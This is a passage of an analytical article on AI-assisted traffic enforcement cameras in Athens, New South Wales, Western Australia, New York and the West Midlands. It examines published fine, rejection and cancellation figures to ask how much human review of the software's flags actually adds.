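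The cameras couldn't distinguish drivers who were breaking the rule from those who had moved into a bus or emergency lane to let an ambulance pass or because a police officer waved them there. Video could settle some of these cases, but the average-speed cases needed no reviewer. Switching off that type of flag on the first day would have removed at least 3,800 cases from a queue that officers couldn't clear.

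The ministry's figures seem much better. Carscoops, citing the national broadcaster ERT, reports that the authorities confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May. Drivers objected to 420 of them, and the state accepted 52 of these objections, or 12%. The government took the low acceptance rate as a sign that the system was reliable.

Most of the 52 successful objections concerned medical emergencies, so they are weak evidence of how well the software or the officers read the pictures. The other 368 objections failed, but that doesn't prove the drivers were guilty, since the figures don't include the reasons for the refusals.

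The two sets of figures also don't match. The ministry confirmed six times as many fines as officers upheld in the leaked figures. The ministry's period starts a little earlier, and its total may include offences or cameras that the leaked figures leave out. Neither count can be used to check the other until someone publishes both for the same dates and offences.

### New South Wales: the seatbelt figures

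In New South Wales, software discards images in which it finds no offence, and people check the rest before any fine goes out. The supplier's staff look at cropped pictures first, followed by transport officials and finally Revenue NSW.

*AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines* (Collis, 2026) uses parliamentary data to describe the first year of seatbelt enforcement, which began in July 2024. The system flagged 85,328 potential offences and the state issued 72,104 fines, so people rejected 13,224 flags, or 15.5%.

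These figures probably don't cover a full year, because the 85,328 flags are fewer than the camera-detected seatbelt fines reported for 2024–25. The same article puts those fines at more than 126,000, and Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) reports a count of 126,728 from the motoring organisation NRMA.

Government releases allow a rough check. The state issued more than 11,400 fines in the first 21 days, or about 540 a day, according to the NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences*. A year later, the NSW Government's *Buckle up* reported that offences had fallen by 60%. If daily fines fell steadily by 60% over the year, the total would be about 139,000, which is fairly close to 126,728 and nearly twice 72,104. The smaller figure may cover only July to December 2024. The rejection rate could still be right for that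 period if both counts cover the same months.

The New South Wales software probably flagged more than the 85,328 cases, too. The cameras checked 140 million vehicles in their first year. Even if only half passed in the period covered, the 85,328 cases amount to about one vehicle in 820, whereas Queensland's software flagged one assessment in 77. The 15.5% rejection rate is also much closer to the 17% at Queensland's revenue office than to the 95% among the supplier's staff there. So the supplier's staff may have already checked the New South Wales cases, in which case the software alone was wrong much more than 15.5% of the time.

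Some of the rejected flags may also have been real offences that reviewers dropped for lack of proof. The state hasn't said how many of the 13,224 rejections were for unclear pictures and how many for pictures that showed a properly worn belt.

### Phone fines withdrawn in 2024

New South Wales withdrew 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5% of those issued, according to McCowen. These cases had already passed the human check, so they show that it let through mistakes or doubtful cases. McCowen attributes all the withdrawals to the software incorrectly flagging drivers. That may be too simple, because authorities can also withdraw fines out of leniency or because of paperwork errors, and McCowen gives no breakdown.

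Even if only one in five of the withdrawals resulted from a misread picture, about 1.1% of phone fines would have been wrongful, eleven times the limit of one in 1,000 used in the earlier examples. That figure excludes innocent drivers who paid. Collis reports that the state hasn't released the share of phone flags that its reviewers reject, so outsiders can't compare the errors reviewers catch with those they miss.

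Avinash Singh, a defence lawyer who acted in the Byron Bay case, says his recent clients had wallets, glasses cases and battery packs that the cameras misidentified as phones. He also told carsales that there is "no way of confirming" that a human checked an image. Singh sees only drivers who want to fight their fines, so his cases can't show how common the errors are. His complaint about human checks is stronger, because an agency could easily answer it by recording who decided each case and when, and giving the driver that record.

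### The proposal to drop the human check

In 2026 Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, proposed ending human verification of the images, according to WhichCar. Software would then handle everything from the photograph to the penalty notice. The proposal is part of the state's 2026 Road Safety Action Plan, which also includes trials of automated enforcement for high-risk behaviour.

WhichCar describes a fully automatic system with no exception for doubtful images, whereas a clear-and-fine system would still refer some cases to a person. The proposal had not yet gone to the government when WhichCar reported it, and no decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. As recently as February, an agency spokesman had stressed that the cameras were AI-assisted rather than fully automated and that trained staff reviewed the images.

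The agency says it wants to streamline the work. This seems reasonable, since human reviewers agree with most of the flags that reach the last stage, and a driver who hears about an offence sooner is more likely to remember it. Critics say that without a human check the software will misidentify offences, and they compare the plan to Robodebt.

The figures support the critics. If the state had automatically fined everyone in the 85,328 seatbelt cases, it would have sent 13,224 notices that its own staff thought it shouldn't send. At the $410 penalty that applied when enforcement began, those notices would have totalled about $5.4 million. If the supplier's staff had already removed the worst flags from the 85,328, dropping their check too would produce far more such notices.

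Robodebt is a less exact comparison, because holding a phone while driving is an offence, whereas Robodebt's income averaging had no basis in law. The barrister's opinion on Revenue NSW's bank orders is a closer precedent, because officers also have discretion over fines. Parliament could fix that problem by changing the law, but the change would not make the software more accurate.

Most of the seatbelt fines also depend on a fairly subtle judgement. In the cameras' first year, 88% were for belts worn incorrectly and 12% for belts not worn at all, according to NRMA figures reported by Xinhua. Switzer describes a New South Wales woman who argued that her belt sat properly between her shoulder and collarbone, but she failed to overturn the fine. *Who knew wearing my hair in a bun could save me $423?*, published in Narromine News, describes a fine that its writer says was a mistake because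 her hair hid the belt from the camera. She lives in the Australian Capital Territory and would have to contest the fine in an interstate court.

She doesn't object to using AI, but she wants staff to have enough time to look at photos properly and to be told to dismiss ambiguous ones. A lawyer told WhichCar that some drivers have successfully challenged fines based on ambiguous photos, but it would have been cheaper for everyone if the reviewer had dropped those cases at the start.

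A more cautious version of the proposal might be defensible. For each offence (phones, missing belts and belts worn incorrectly), the agency could sort past cases by score and check whether reviewers almost never reject those above a certain value. If such a value exists for missing belts, the agency could test automatic fines for missing-belt cases above it against independent checkers with better images, and keep referring all other cases. The published average of 15.5% doesn't show whether this would work, because the rejected cases might all have low scores or might be spread evenly up to 0.99.

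### Western Australia: error or leniency?

Western Australia began fining drivers using evidence from AI cameras on 8 October 2025, after an eight-month trial without penalties. Software flags possible offences. A transport official assesses every image before a fine goes out, and again if the driver asks for a review, a spokesperson said in WhichCar's *Majority of AI Seatbelt Fines Overturned in Western Australia* (2026).

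By 17 April 2026 the state had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines. Drivers asked for a review of 3,381, and the department cancelled 2,043 of those, worth about 1.1 million dollars. The cancellations are 60% of the fines reviewed and 3.8% of all fines, and each side in the argument cites the percentage that supports its position.

Reece Whitby, the road safety minister, prefers the smaller one. *'Outrageous Mess'* (Ho, 2026) reports that he called the result a sign of a "good system" and took the lack of complaints to mean that most drivers accept they did something wrong. He also said the department had waived fines for people who received several in quick succession before they knew about the cameras. Ross Taylor, who campaigns against the cameras, dismissed this as spin. Basil Zempilas, the opposition leader, said the government should have solved the problems during the trial.

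Whitby is right that a cancelled fine doesn't necessarily mean the image was misread. Suppose a driver passes the same camera with her seat belt under her arm on five mornings before the first notice arrives. If the department keeps the first fine and cancels the rest, it has cancelled four out of five without finding any mistake in the images.

*More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* reports that the department told the press 99% of the fines were correct. Taken literally, that means about 540 were incorrect, so about 1,500 of the 2,043 cancellations would have been for other reasons, such as leniency. This is the only available way to separate incorrect fines from those cancelled for other reasons, and it depends on what the department counts as correct.

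By the department's figure, one fine in 100 was wrong after an official had approved it. The true share is probably higher, since some innocent drivers pay without asking for a review. If one in three wrongly fined drivers asked for a review and all of them won, about 1,600 fines were wrong, or 3% of the total. The minister's reading leaves out the drivers who don't ask, and the process gives them a reason not to, since 4X4 Australia reports that the department warned drivers to expect a wait of up to 20 business days.

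The critics' 60% figure is no better as an error rate, because it covers only the 6% of fines that drivers asked the department to review.

Many disputes are about who should pay. A large share of the fines are for passengers, particularly children, wearing a belt incorrectly. Under the state's rules, the driver is liable regardless of what they knew or intended. *‘Prove it’* describes Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker who received four notices because a client she was driving repeatedly broke the seatbelt rules. She said she might lose her licence after 20 years with a clean record.

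Neither a better classifier nor a closer review of the photographs would help Figomnari. Parliament could change the rule, or the department could ask for an explanation before issuing a fine. The state's Road Safety Commission said it was considering whether passengers should be liable instead. ABC News reported that Rita Saffioti, the transport minister, said people could appeal in "exceptional circumstances". Appeals help only drivers who know about them and have time to write.

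More recent totals are harder to use. In November 2026 Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* reported that 300,000 drivers had been fined, while Taylor told Perth radio that the cameras had led to about 85,000 fines. The larger figure may include speeding fines, since the state's safety cameras also detect speeding, and the smaller one may cover only seatbelt fines.

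If Taylor's figure counts seatbelt fines, drivers received about 137 a day after mid-April, down from about 280 a day in the first six months. That fall would be good for road safety, but if error rates stayed the same, it would also have doubled the share of fines that are wrongful.

The programme was due to start issuing fines and demerit points from four more fixed cameras on 1 December 2026, according to 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026). The state had announced that new cameras on the Mitchell Freeway would start with six months of caution notices from 1 June, although drivers there could be fined for speeding from the first day (WA Government's *Mitchell Freeway safety cameras operational from 1 June*).

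A caution period is the best time to measure errors, because a wrong notice does little harm. The department could draw 3,000 caution notices at random and have independent staff check them against every available frame. If 1% were wrong, the staff would find about 30 errors, enough to see which camera angles or types of clothing cause them. Appeals are almost useless for measuring errors at this stage, since few people will contest a notice that carries no fine.

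### New York: the right picture and the wrong map

In New York, a system made by Hayden AI uses cameras behind bus windscreens to detect vehicles stopped in bus lanes and record the evidence. The city's transportation department says that a person reviews every violation before a ticket is issued.

In 2024 this process produced about 3,800 mistaken tickets on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 went to vehicles in legal parking spaces. The bus lane on the M79 route has gaps where drivers may park at certain times, and nobody had programmed these into the system. The other 3,000 or so went to vehicles photographed during a 60-day warning period, when even drivers who had blocked the lane shouldn't have been fined.

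Charley Territo of Hayden AI told Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*, that the problem had nothing to do with the AI and was "really a configuration issue". That seems a fair description of the cause, since the software recognised and located the cars correctly. But a confidence score for "stopped vehicle" doesn't reflect whether the map or the calendar is correct, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have helped.

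Human reviewers should have done better here than with the HADECS3X cameras, because this error was sometimes visible in the photograph. Johnatan Cuji, one of the drivers, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed his car before the start of the bus lane. A reviewer who compared the photograph with the parking signs could have dropped that case.

The city declined to explain how its reviewers missed hundreds of these errors, or how many reviewers it employs. Its automated cameras of all kinds issue more than 40,000 violations a day. If each took 30 seconds to check, the city would need about 42 reviewers checking for eight hours a day. Without the staffing figure, the statement that a human reviews each ticket gives little indication of how carefully they check it.

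Errors that are rare overall can also affect the same driver repeatedly. Cameras on buses had issued more than 530,000 tickets since 2019, and the 870 for legal parking were about 0.16% of them. But George Han, a doctor who parked in legal spaces on the M79 route, received about a dozen tickets, three of them in one day. He tried to contest them without much success, and the apologies came only after a television station covered his case.

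Mistakes like these cluster in one place, so they are easy to detect by other means. The system could abstain on a whole street, however confident it is about each car, when one stretch of kerb suddenly produces many violations or one car receives several tickets at the same spot. Before ticketing starts on a new route, someone could also walk it and compare the signs with the software's map.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, acknowledged that a warning period is supposed to give the operator time for such checks. In this case the software also had the wrong dates for the warning period, so drivers received bills before the error was found. The MTA cancelled the tickets and promised refunds.

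The MTA reports that buses are 5% faster on the routes with cameras and have had 20% fewer collisions. Human review failed to catch a mapping problem in Alameda, California, as well as in New York. Another bus agency there sent $110 tickets to drivers who had parked legally away from a bus stop, and it too said that staff reviewed its cases (Rutgers CUPR's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions*).

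### The West Midlands: 19,000 potential offences

In March 2026, the West Midlands in England ran a two-week trial of cameras that detect drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts. The cameras, supplied by AECOM and Acusensus, stood outside one fire station in Birmingham and another in Wolverhampton. Nobody was fined. The West Midlands Combined Authority published the results in October in *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*.

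| Site | Potential seatbelt offences | Potential phone offences |
|---|---|---|
| Ladywood, Birmingham | 11,144 | 1,163 |
| Fallings Park, Wolverhampton | 6,081 | 757 |
| Both | 17,225 | 1,920 |

The total is 19,145, which the authority calls "driving violations" in its headline but further down describes as potential offences found in "initial image scans". People did not check all of them. Human operators tested the technology's accuracy on a sample of 8,024 images, and the authority hasn't said what they found. It also hasn't said whether the sample came from the flagged images or from all the images the cameras took.

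The number of offences depends heavily on the missing result, the share of flags that reviewers upheld. If they upheld about 4%, the rate at which Queensland's raw flags led to fines, there would be some 800 offences. At the rate for seatbelt cases in New South Wales, there would be about 16,200. The mayor, Richard Parker, said that the number of people risking their lives was "far higher than we expected", but that conclusion depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

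Some drivers may also be counted twice. One published picture shows a driver with no seatbelt and a phone at his ear, which could count as two potential offences. The authority didn't say how many vehicles passed the cameras, so the totals don't show what share of drivers were breaking the law.

The authority already has the data to clear up much of this. If the 8,024 images were a random sample of the flags, the share that reviewers confirmed would give the precision to within about one percentage point. It should publish that share separately for phones and seatbelts before the police decide whether to use the cameras for enforcement.

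### Measuring what referral is worth

| Programme | What the software decided | What people decided | Main figures | What the figures can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 2026 | Which cases to flag | Police officers upheld or rejected flags | 13,000 flags, 5,500 reviewed, 400 upheld (leaked); 2,453 fines, 52 of 420 objections accepted (ministry) | How many of the 7,500 unreviewed flags were valid; why the two sets of figures differ |
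| New South Wales, seatbelts, from July 2024 | Which images to delete and which to flag | Staff checked flags before any fine | 85,328 flags, 72,104 fines | Why staff rejected 13,224 flags; how many fines were wrongful |
| New South Wales, phones, 2024 | The same | The same | 8,569 fines withdrawn, about 5.5% | How many withdrawals were for misread images; how many flags staff rejected |
| Western Australia, seatbelts, October 2025 to April 2026 | Which cases to flag | An official assessed each image, and again on review | 53,890 fines, 3,381 reviews, 2,043 cancelled | How many cancellations were for errors; how many innocent drivers paid |
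| New York bus lanes, 2024 | Which stopped vehicles to report | A city employee reviewed each violation | About 3,800 mistaken tickets, over 870 for legal parking | How many errors reviewers caught; how long they looked |
| West Midlands, March 2026 | Which images showed potential offences | Operators checked a sample of 8,024 images | 19,145 potential offences, no fines | How many were real; how many vehicles passed |

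In all the programmes in the table that issue fines, people check the software's flags, but none of the figures measures how much this checking helps. Counting the flags that reviewers reject isn't enough, because the value of a rejection depends on whether the driver was innocent, and the reviewer's decision alone can't establish that.

In the New South Wales seatbelt programme, whether reviewing all 85,328 flags was better than fining everyone flagged depends on how many of the 13,224 drivers rejected at review were innocent. Using the earlier costs of 400 for a wrongful fine, 40 for a missed offence and 2 for a review, if 90% were innocent, the reviews prevented about 11,900 wrongful fines, let about 1,320 offenders go and left the state about 4.5 million better off. If only 10% were innocent, the reviews would have left it about 118,000 worse off.

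In the second case, most of the drivers whose cases were rejected would be guilty, but the reviewers might still have been right to reject those cases for lack of proof. The calculation therefore can't settle whether to keep the check, but it does show that an agency needs more than a rejection rate to demonstrate the value of its reviewers or to justify removing them.

Politicians have asked for some of the missing information. In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice* (2025), Michael Berkman put his questions about error rates and contested fines to the state's Treasurer. He also asked for the "business rules" that officers use to decide whether an offence has occurred. Those rules would show what an officer is supposed to do with an unclear picture. To measure what referral adds, an operator would also have to publish the following from its records and audits, for the same dates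 and separately for each type of offence:

- the number of images at each stage, including flags that nobody has reviewed yet, with the first check by a supplier's staff counted separately from later ones;
- the number of referred cases in each band of scores, and the share that reviewers rejected in each band;
- the reasons for rejection, with "the picture shows no offence" kept apart from "the picture is unclear", "the driver is exempt" and "the law doesn't allow this fine";
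- the results of the independent audit, for the rejected flags as well as the fines;
- the number of fines withdrawn for a misread image, for a wrong map, date or plate, and out of leniency;
- the average time and cost of a review, and the number of cases dropped because nobody had time to look at them.
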